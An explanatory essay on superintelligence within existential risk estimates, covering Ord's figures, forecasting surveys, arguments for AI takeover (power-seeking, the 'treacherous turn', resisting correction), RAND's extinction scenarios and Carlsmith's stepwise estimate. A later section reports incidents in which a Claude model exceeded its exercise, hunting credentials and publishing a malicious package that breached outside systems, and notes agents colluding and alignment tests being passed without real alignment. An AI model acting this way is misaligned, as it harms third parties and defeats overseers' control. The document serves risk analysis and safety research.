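# Superintelligence as a Component of Existential Risk Estimates

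## What an existential risk estimate measures, and where superintelligence appears in it

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe within a stated period. Philosophers, scientists and forecasters have been estimating it since the 1990s, and many give a separate figure for each threat, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known figures come from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. Ord put the total risk for the next hundred years at 1 in 6. His largest figure for a single threat is 1 in 10, for "unaligned artificial intelligence".

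Ord is mainly referring there to superintelligence, a machine intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Such a machine would be more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most work humans can do, though definitions vary. The largest number in the table is therefore a forecast about a machine that nobody has built yet, while the same column also includes asteroids, which have hit the Earth many times.

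### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, used "existential" only for threats that could annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adopts his wording. The two definitions differ slightly on AI, because a machine that killed everyone would itself be intelligent life from Earth. Bostrom still classifies that case as extinction, and it clearly counts under Ord's definition.

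If an asteroid ten kilometres across hit the Earth and killed everyone, that would be both extinction and an existential catastrophe. An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot win back, could be an existential catastrophe even if billions of people survived. A nuclear war between Russia and the United States would be a global catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports that one team of modellers expects such a war to kill over 5 billion people, while another predicts less soot and a milder outcome. But ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it is unlikely to cause extinction directly, and if the survivors rebuilt, humanity would still have its potential.

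"Global catastrophe" has no agreed threshold. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal of 10 million deaths and another of 10% of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, at least 17 million people, so it meets the first threshold but not the second. In the large forecasting studies of the 2020s, the term means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

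How much the choice of outcome matters is easiest to see where the same people have answered for several outcomes at once. In July 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants at a conference in Oxford for their best guesses about disasters before 2100, at three levels of severity. The median answers were these:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
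|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction from any cause | | | 19% |

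Quoting the 10% estimate for a nuclear war that kills a billion people as an estimate for extinction would overstate the respondents' view tenfold. The same mistake would overstate it a hundredfold for a natural pandemic. It would make no difference for AI, because the figures in the last two columns are equal. The typical respondent apparently thought that an AI disaster big enough to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone. This is part of why AI ranks much higher on lists of existential risks than on lists of disasters in general.

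Later forecasts show the same gap. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reproduces figures from a forecasting tournament. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts, gave a 9% chance of global catastrophe by 2100 and a 1% chance of extinction. Specialists in the various risks gave 20% and 6%.

### Probability as a degree of belief

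An existential risk estimate such as 1 in 10 expresses a degree of belief, because there is no record of superintelligences destroying civilisations from which to calculate a frequency. It states how strongly a person expects something, given what they know, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Someone who puts a catastrophe at 1 in 10 should find it about as surprising as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. Two people who have different information, or who judge the same information differently, can hold different figures without either having made an arithmetic mistake.

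Bostrom says that probability in this field means "the best current subjective estimate". He therefore counts the first atomic bomb test as the first man-made existential risk, even though physicists now know that the explosion could not have ignited the atmosphere. People at the time could not be sure of this, and people have to act on what they know. Under this definition, an existential risk can shrink either because the world becomes safer or because people learn that the danger was smaller than they thought.

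### Outcome, period and response

A risk estimate such as "17%" is nearly meaningless unless its author specifies the outcome, the time period, and the assumptions about how people will behave during that period.

Differences in the outcome being estimated cause the most trouble. Aird (2020) collected dozens of such estimates in a database, including the astronomer Martin Rees's 2003 judgement that the odds of our present civilisation surviving the century are "no better than fifty-fifty". That implies a risk at least three times Ord's 1 in 6. But another civilisation could replace ours if it fell, so Rees's figure could be right without Ord's being too low. Aird remarks that it is often hard to be sure exactly what an estimate refers to.

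Differences of period are more tractable, because simple arithmetic removes most of them. Let *P* be the risk over *N* years and *r* the risk in a single year. If *r* is the same every year, then getting through the whole period means getting through each year in turn, so $(1-r)^N = 1-P$, and

$$r = 1 - (1 - P)^{1/N}$$

For Ord's total, taken as 17% over 100 years, this gives $r = 1 - 0.83^{1/100}$, or about 0.19% a year. Dividing 17% by 100 gives 0.17%, which is a little too low because humanity faces the later years only if it survives the earlier ones.

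The formula assumes that the risk is constant. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) uses it to convert the 2008 survey's 10% estimate for an engineered pandemic that kills a billion people into roughly 0.1% a year, or 2.3% by 2042. The paper calls the assumption "doubtless wrong, but hopefully not too wrong". It then suggests that a range more like 4% to 12% may fit severe engineered pandemics, arguing that better biotechnology and AI will probably increase the danger over time.

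A constant annual rate is a fair approximation for asteroids but a poor one for superintelligence, which cannot take over before it exists and presumably poses much of its danger in the years around its arrival. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 converts to about 0.1% a year, but we can infer almost nothing from that average about the risk in 2027 or in 2060.

Finally, an estimator must choose whether to allow for humanity's response. They can assume that today's level of concern and spending will continue, or try to guess how much people will do once a danger becomes more obvious. The resulting estimates may differ by a lot, and many short statements of a risk leave out which assumption the estimator made.

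### How AI came onto the lists

Machines appeared among the threats before they had a number of their own. The philosopher John Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, put the risk of human extinction within five centuries at 40%. Leslie had at first been inclined to say 5%. What changed his mind was the doomsday argument, which holds, roughly, that a person living now should be surprised to be among the very earliest humans, and should therefore doubt that vast numbers are still to come. Most of the 40% thus came from an abstract argument about humanity's place in time, and very little of it from evidence about any particular threat. (Leslie's book of the same year gives 30%, which by the formula above is only about 7% a century.)

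Leslie's article in Times Higher Education does discuss computers, though in a form that now looks unfamiliar. Leslie wrote that AI researchers often expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century, and that several suggested it might be good if machines replaced everybody, since machines could be happier, longer-lived and smarter. Leslie objected that nobody knew whether computers would be conscious, and so whether their lives would be worth living. The worry was at least partly about people who wanted the replacement to happen. Three years later, *Risking human extinction* (Leslie, 1999) still listed "computers replacing humans entirely" alongside nuclear war, new diseases and runaway greenhouse warming.

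Later estimates took up the scenario in Bostrom's 2002 paper, in which nobody intends the disaster. Under the heading "badly programmed superintelligence", he described designers who mistakenly give a machine the wrong goals, and its intellectual advantage lets it carry them out at humanity's expense. He ranked the possible causes of sudden extinction roughly by probability and put this one fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. Asteroid or comet impact came tenth. He offered the ranking as a basis for discussion and gave no percentages for individual causes, though Aird records Bostrom's overall estimate for existential disaster as probably 25% or more.

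Respondents to a survey at the 2008 conference put the chance of human extinction from superintelligent AI at 5%, tied with nanotechnology weapons for the highest estimate of any single risk. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they expected several biases to have affected the rest. The respondents had also chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes. Still, the survey was the closest thing to a full set of estimates until Ord's.

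### Ord's table

Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe, extinction or otherwise, over the hundred years to 2120. The rows below follow Aird's transcription.

| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **Total natural risk** | **1 in 10,000** |
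| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 |
| **Total anthropogenic risk** | **1 in 6** |
| **Total existential risk** | **1 in 6** |

Anthropogenic risks are those that human activity creates. They account for essentially all of the total risk, so including natural risks doesn't change the total. Ord counts "naturally" arising pandemics (the quotation marks are his) as anthropogenic because air travel and other features of modern life have changed how diseases arise and spread. The category "other anthropogenic risks" includes nanotechnology, dystopian regimes, microbes brought back from other planets, and radical scientific experiments.

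Ord asks readers not to treat the figures as objective or precise. "Their purpose is to show the right order of magnitude", he writes, and each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI, that means a range of about 3% to 30%. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, an essay from the same year, Aird found even a factor of 3 surprisingly confident. The AI figure could be orders of magnitude too high, though it cannot be a hundred times too low, since no probability exceeds 1.

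Other people's numbers bear Aird out. His database includes a reply to Ord by James Fodor, who put the risk from unaligned AI over a hundred years at 0.05%, looking at one pathway only and warning readers not to take the number very seriously. It also includes a figure of 50% for AI-induced existential catastrophe from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. That is a thousandfold spread among people writing in the same year. Where estimates do agree, Aird cautions, the agreement may mean little, because many of the estimators had seen one another's figures. (The gap between AI and asteroids survives all this. Even Fodor's number is 500 times Ord's figure for impacts.)

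The scope of the AI row is also uncertain. Misaligned, or "unaligned", AI normally means a system that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, and Ord's discussion focuses on such a system seizing control of the future. But he also mentions a slow handover of power to machines and the deliberate misuse of very powerful AI. Aird's essay could not settle whether the 1 in 10 covers those too, or what the estimate implies about a system that faithfully serves a malicious owner. If Ord left such cases out and they are not negligible, the part of his total that comes from AI should be larger than 1 in 10.

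Finally, Ord's figures already allow for substantial efforts to reduce the risks, and he says they would have been substantially higher otherwise. He compares the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which humanity will probably remove before pulling the trigger. This implies a total risk nearer 1 in 3 without those efforts. So the 1 in 10 for AI is the risk Ord expects to remain after a good deal of work on safety. It would be a mistake to cite it as a reason why that work is unnecessary.

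### "The Precipice Revisited"

In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reassessed four of the rows. He said climate risk had fallen because the world was no longer on the path of highest emissions and climate scientists had narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Much of the existential risk had come from the chance that the true figure was above 4.5°C, which was about 1 in 6 on the older assessment. The newer assessment makes such extremes less likely. Part of this improvement, as in Bostrom's atomic bomb example, came from learning that the climate was probably less sensitive than feared, rather than from making it less sensitive.

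Nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, was due to expire in February 2026 and could not be renewed again. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had stopped funding it. Ord had kept his estimate of nuclear risk low partly because there was no known way for a war with existing arsenals to cause extinction, but he now expected the arsenals to grow.

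He saw changes in pandemic risk in both directions. Covid had exposed weak institutions, and governments had spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. Language models, AI systems trained on huge quantities of text, might also make it easier for people with bad intentions to learn how to engineer a pathogen. But several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, compared with a previous record of ten years.

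Developments in AI were also mixed. When Ord wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents, which were trained to beat an opponent and not trained on human values. By 2024 language models had replaced them. These were trained on an enormous amount of text about human values and were not inherently agents, so the scenario behind his estimate no longer applied directly. Ord did expect people to make powerful agents out of them, and developers have since done so, which makes the shift to language models less reassuring now than it was in 2024. He thought the race between the largest technology companies was making the situation worse, while governments' sudden interest was helping.

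Ord gave no new probabilities. He said that the old ones were round numbers, mostly powers of ten, and that by that measure no risk had shifted very much. He does not appear to have published a revised table since. Rounding this coarse can hide large changes. If Ord rounded the AI entry to the nearest power of ten, it would be 1 in 10 whether he believed the risk was 5% or 25%.

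## Why a superintelligent machine might cause an existential catastrophe

The high estimates for AI rest on an argument. Bostrom gave the standard version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, gave a far more confident one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The title is their conclusion, at least for a superintelligence made with anything like present techniques. Both books rely on roughly the same five premises:

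1. People can build a superintelligence.
2. It may have goals that its makers did not intend.
3. Most goals would give it a reason to gain power and to resist correction.
4. Being far more capable than people, it could succeed.
5. Humanity could not undo the result.

A "goal" here is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a machine can be dangerous without being conscious or hostile. A chess program, for example, can checkmate its opponent without feeling anything.

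### Building a superintelligence

Human brains show that matter can be intelligent, and Bostrom saw no reason to think that evolution had produced the highest intelligence possible. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2014 ran at about two billion cycles a second. A computer can also fill a warehouse, since it doesn't have to fit inside a skull. Anyone with one copy of a program can make thousands more.

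Models have improved so much since 2025 that the doubts then common about whether the industry was on the right path to AGI are now mostly of historical interest. An article that year from Brookings, an American think tank, reported that many researchers did not expect AGI to come from systems that predict the next word, and cited the troubled development of GPT-5 as a sign that progress was slowing.

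The more serious dispute is about speed. Bostrom writes the rate at which a system's intelligence *I* improves as

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

where *O* is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system and *R*, which he calls recalcitrance, is how hard it is to improve further. While people do the work, *O* changes slowly. Once the system does most of the work on itself, *O* grows along with *I*. If *R* then stays constant, growth is exponential.

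The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), thinks *R* is likely to rise steeply. Good ideas tend to get harder to find. For example, doubling the density of computer chips at the usual rate came to require 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Bottlenecks also limit growth, because a process can't go much faster than its slowest step, such as building a chip factory. In Bostrom's equation, growth is only linear if *R* rises in proportion to *I*, and it slows down if *R* rises faster than that.

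This is a good objection to an intelligence explosion, but the first premise doesn't require one, since a machine could also overtake humanity over thirty years. A slow rise would give people more time to notice mistakes while they could still fix them, so someone who accepts Thorstad's argument should probably lower their estimate of the risk, but not to zero.

AI systems already do some of the work of improving AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a critic's complaint that Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model, now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that this was ordinary business. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, had access to much of the company's private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible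 that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in this area. That suggests *O* is starting to depend on *I*, but we can infer little from it about *R*, the quantity Thorstad is worried about.

### Goals that nobody intended

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. His best-known example is a machine whose final goal is to make paperclips. If it were more intelligent, it would make more paperclips, and there is no obvious point at which it would switch to a more worthwhile goal.

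The thesis is only that such a machine is possible, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we should expect unintended goals, given how companies make AI. Engineers run an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers until a modern system scores well on its training tasks, rather than writing goals into it directly. Many different goals would have earned the same scores, and nobody can yet read the numbers well enough to predict what the system will pursue in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants and produced people who like sugar and sex, and who later invented sucralose and contraception.

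Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021) that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that could outwit humanity at everything would need general intelligence, which would also let it reflect on its goals and give up foolish ones. A machine that keeps making paperclips whatever happens has only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a fixed end. If the machine has general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks false, and if it has only instrumental intelligence, it is unclear why we should expect to lose control of it.

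The usual reply is that the ability to reflect on a goal isn't a reason to drop it. A machine could follow every argument in moral philosophy, predict which people would find each one convincing, and still judge any proposed change of goal by its effect on the supply of paperclips. This seems right. Hacking, persuasion, planning and scientific research are instrumental skills, and a machine that was much better than us at all of them would be dangerous whether or not we called it generally intelligent. But the reply only shows that a very capable system could have bad goals. Ord points out that language models learn from an enormous amount of writing about human values. This is a reason to expect some goals more than others, though nobody knows how strong a reason it is.

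### Power as a means to other ends

Most conceivable goals have nothing to do with ruling the world, but a machine with an unintended goal might still try to rule it. Bostrom's explanation, the "instrumental convergence thesis", is that a few things are useful for almost any goal. An agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it continues to exist, keeps the same goal, and acquires more resources and better technology. Letting someone switch it off or rewrite its goal would usually prevent it from achieving the original goal.

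Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that AI will have no drive to dominate unless somebody builds one in. They said that people confuse this drive with intelligence. In their view, humans have it because they descend from social primates who competed for food and mates, and AI has no such ancestry.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered LeCun the same year with a toy example. A robot's only reward, worth 1, comes from fetching coffee. A certain person will switch it off on the way with probability *p*, unless the robot first presses a button that disables that person. The robot's expected reward is $1 - p$ if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Pressing is therefore better whenever *p* is above 0, even if the robot has no urge to dominate anybody.

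The designers could add a penalty *c* for pressing the button, and the robot would then leave it alone whenever *c* is greater than *p*. LeCun similarly argued that competent engineers will build in constraints, as they do with every other machine. This works for the coffee robot, but in a more capable system the designers would have to anticipate every harmful shortcut or find a general way to rule them out. They would also have to make the penalty effective in a system whose goals they can't inspect. So the disagreement about power becomes a disagreement about the second premise.

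LeCun is right that the drive isn't automatic. Sienicki and Sienicki, who broadly accept the argument from usefulness, say it does not follow "that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention". Whether one does depends on the system and its constraints. A program that translates one document and then stops would gain little from a second data centre, but an agent that works for weeks towards an open-ended target might gain a lot.

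### Whether it could succeed

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict with a superintelligence to a game against a top chess program. An amateur can't predict the program's moves but can easily predict that it will win. Bostrom argues that such a conflict might start without warning, because a system with bad goals would do best to behave well until it was strong enough to win. He calls the change in behaviour the "treacherous turn". If such systems are possible, good behaviour by a weak system is poor evidence about how a stronger one will behave.

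A 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether an AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, who led the three-person team, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team set aside whether an AI would try. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to disprove this by three routes.

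The team found that nuclear weapons would fall short of causing human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. The team thought a combination of pathogens could get close to 100%, but an AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles, but a few hundred megatons of industrial gases much more potent than carbon dioxide would make the whole planet uninhabitable.

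The hypothesis therefore failed, but only narrowly. Vermeer says that none of these scenarios could happen by accident, and that an AI would need four things to carry one out. It would need extinction as an objective. It would need control of the relevant physical systems, such as chemical plants. It would have to persuade people to help and hide what it was doing for long enough. It would also have to keep operating after the society that maintained it had collapsed.

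This is strong evidence that a sudden disaster would leave survivors, but it is weaker evidence against the fourth premise, because a machine could take control without killing everybody. Being scattered across the planet protects people from a disaster better than it protects them from whoever is in charge afterwards. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects that everyone would die if AI systems held all the power and had no motive to keep people alive, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion that boiled the oceans or used up the biosphere. In that case the AI would not need extinction as an objective, so the first of RAND's four requirements would not apply. Others reply that a superintelligence would find methods RAND never considered. They may be right, but it is hard to know how much weight to give methods that nobody can describe.

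### Whether the loss would be permanent

Extinction is permanent, but a takeover that left people alive might not be, because every empire in history has eventually fallen or changed beyond recognition. This usually happens because rulers die, their successors want something different, and officials and soldiers change sides. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that these causes might not apply to a regime run by AI. An AI system could store its goals exactly, compare copies of them to catch errors, and fill every post with copies of itself. They think that institutions built this way could pursue the same values for millions of years. They are describing what the technology would make possible, and a real takeover might be much messier. Still, people who had lost control to such a regime would have little reason to expect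 to regain it by waiting.

### What present systems have done

Until recently this debate had very little evidence. Anthropic published some in September 2026, in an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which the model had to retrieve a piece of secret data from a target machine. The instructions said there was no internet connection, but there was one because of a configuration mistake.

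The worst case involved a model named Claude Mythos 5, which tried to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to do this, and a phone number to register the address. It tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When this failed, it found a free email provider and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. This is a small-scale example of the pattern Bostrom predicted. Nobody had trained the model to seek phone numbers or money, but it pursued both because they were useful for getting the flag.

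The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic tested this by rerunning it from various points in the episode with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that its surroundings were real barely changed its behavior, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It now attributes them to two kinds of misalignment: reasoning biased towards conclusions that let the model continue, and recklessness in pursuing the task. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

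However, the incidents don't look much like the start of a takeover. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempt to hide evidence and no coordination with other agents. In some cases the models tried to abandon the exercise. These findings cover only these four cases and come from the company that made the models, although METR has begun an independent investigation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with the internet deliberately switched on, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI had been communicating and cooperating before their July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

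Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, which is perhaps the most worrying admission in the September assessment. If developers can miss this in a model that doesn't try to hide it, they would presumably find it harder to detect in one that does.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Three METR researchers reviewed the reasoning behind the new rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report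 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed the review.

Other assessments agree about capabilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start a small rogue operation but could not make it robust against shutdown. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) summarises, also found that present systems can't cause humanity to lose control and would first have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown.

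So the fourth premise is false of present systems, which is most of the reason they are safe. That isn't very comforting, because companies are working hard to make their systems more capable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. There is also no good way to watch for such a change. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the models to pass them.

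### What the AI component may include

The argument's conclusion is that humanity permanently loses control, but this does not determine what happens to people afterward. An estimate of "AI risk" might cover any of four outcomes, depending on how the question is worded.

| Outcome | Counts as extinction? | Counts as AI takeover? | Counts as existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | Yes | Only if AI systems took control | Yes |
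| AI systems seize control and some people survive | No | Yes | Yes, if most of humanity's potential is lost |
| People gradually lose control to AI systems | No | Depends on the definition | Yes, if permanent |
| People use AI to rule permanently | No | No | Yes, if it destroys most of humanity's potential |

Greenblatt's notes show how much the choice between the first two rows can matter. He guesses that if misaligned AI systems took over, about 50% of people alive at the time would die in expectation, and that the chance of extinction would be about 25%. He defines extinction as the takeover causing every human to die within 300 years. Someone who accepts these figures and puts the chance of such a takeover at 10% should put the chance of extinction by this route at 2.5% and the expected death toll at 5% of humanity, or roughly 400 million people. Their figure for existential catastrophe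 could still be close to 10%, since Greenblatt expects the survivors to be powerless and the future to be much worse.

Greenblatt expects many people to survive because keeping them alive would probably delay the AI systems' industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. So a very slight motive to keep people alive might be enough, whether it came from training or from a trade with someone else who cared, such as aliens the systems met later. He puts the chance of at least a slight motive at 85%, and the chance that it would fail to save people anyway at 20%. That gives about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a small motive exists and is enough. His 25% estimate for extinction comes mostly from industrial expansion (15%). Deaths during the takeover add about 5%, and systems that actively want people dead add 4%.

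Greenblatt calls these "pretty low-effort notes", and the result depends heavily on the 85%. One reader replied that they could not put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people above 10–15%. With that input, the 70% falls to about 10%, and extinction becomes the likely result of a takeover. An AI might also have motives for killing people even if keeping them alive took few resources. *But why would the AI kill us?*, an online essay, argues that an AI would not want to leave clever antagonists alive or let people build a rival AI. A reply to that essay put the chance that a takeover kills billions nearer to 50% than 99%.

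The outcome in the third row of the table can come about without violence. Sienicki and Sienicki separate routes that pass through a catastrophe from one that does not. On a catastrophic route, some failure or misuse of AI has serious effects, which spread because nobody manages to stop them. Civilisation suffers a disaster and fails to recover. On the gradual route, people hand over more and more important decisions to AI systems, perhaps for good reasons each time, until they have no realistic way of taking them back. They may be rich and healthy throughout. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability for either route, and they warn that delegation alone isn't enough for an existential catastrophe, since people may keep the ability to reverse it.

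This split greatly affects forecasts. The large forecasting studies define a global catastrophe by its death toll, so a forecaster who was certain that the gradual route would happen, and that no other catastrophe would, should put the probability of a global catastrophe at 0% and of an existential catastrophe at 100%. The two routes also require different evidence. RAND's work on pathogens and greenhouse gases doesn't help predict whether governments will keep the ability to overrule their AI systems.

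In the last row of the table, the AI does exactly what its owners tell it to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential outcome of AI, alongside extinction and permanent disempowerment. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials willing to obey, and obedient machines could do much of that work. Of the first four premises, this outcome requires only that somebody can build the machines, not that the machines have unintended goals or seize power. Solving alignment, in the narrow sense of making a system do what its owner intends, would greatly reduce the risk in the second row but might increase the risk in this one.

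## Estimating the AI risk by multiplying the steps of an argument

An argument with several premises can yield a number as well as a conclusion. The estimator lists the steps that would all have to happen for a catastrophe to occur, gives each one a probability, and multiplies. Each figure has to be a conditional probability, meaning the probability of one event given that another has happened. If the steps are $A_1$ to $A_n$, then

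$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times \dots \times P(A_n \mid A_1, \dots, A_{n-1})$$

The probability of each step in an argument can depend on whether the earlier steps happened. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, but wet weather tends to last, so Sunday is wet 60% of the time after a wet Saturday. The chance of rain on both days is then 30% × 60%, or 18%. Multiplying 30% × 30% would give only 9%.

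People accept the formula because it is a theorem of probability, but they disagree about which steps to include and whether anyone can estimate the conditional probabilities well.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, who then worked at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070.

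Carlsmith considered systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring a lot of power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand the world well enough to see what power over people would get them. He calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). An APS system could be very bad at other tasks, so it need not be a superintelligence.

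| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
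| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress. On the second step, he thought planning and strategic awareness might be less useful than they seem, in which case collections of narrow systems could do most tasks. On the third, he thought it would be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power, whatever the circumstances. But the step concerns only the circumstances a system would actually meet, and he thought training against visible power-seeking might do much to prevent it in those.

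For the fourth step, he expected smaller accidents to come first and make people more cautious. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and companies have strong reasons to avoid mistakes of that size. He still went as high as 65% because there would be many developers, and he expected the least careful ones to take the risk and put pressure on the others. The fifth figure reflects how much further a very expensive disaster would have to go to end human control. He admits he hadn't thought very much about the sixth.

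Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases that skip a step, such as a system somebody builds out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He leaves out people using AI to seize power, and misaligned systems that do harm without seeking power. His 5% therefore covers one part of the AI component, though probably the part most people have in mind.

He asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". Using the lowest and highest figures he found plausible for each step gave a range of about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

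### The later revision, and other inputs

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he didn't give new figures for the steps or explain the change. If he had become certain of the first step and left the others unchanged, the product would have risen only to 7.9%, and certainty about the second as well would have raised it to 9.9%. So he had probably become more worried about at least one later step, or about the routes that the six steps leave out.

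The AI progress of 2025 and 2026 bears most directly on the first two steps. Developers have turned language models into agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and AI now does some kinds of research better than the best humans. This makes Carlsmith's 65% for the first step look much too low. It also removes most of the reason for his 20% doubt about the second, since the leading companies are competing to build agents.

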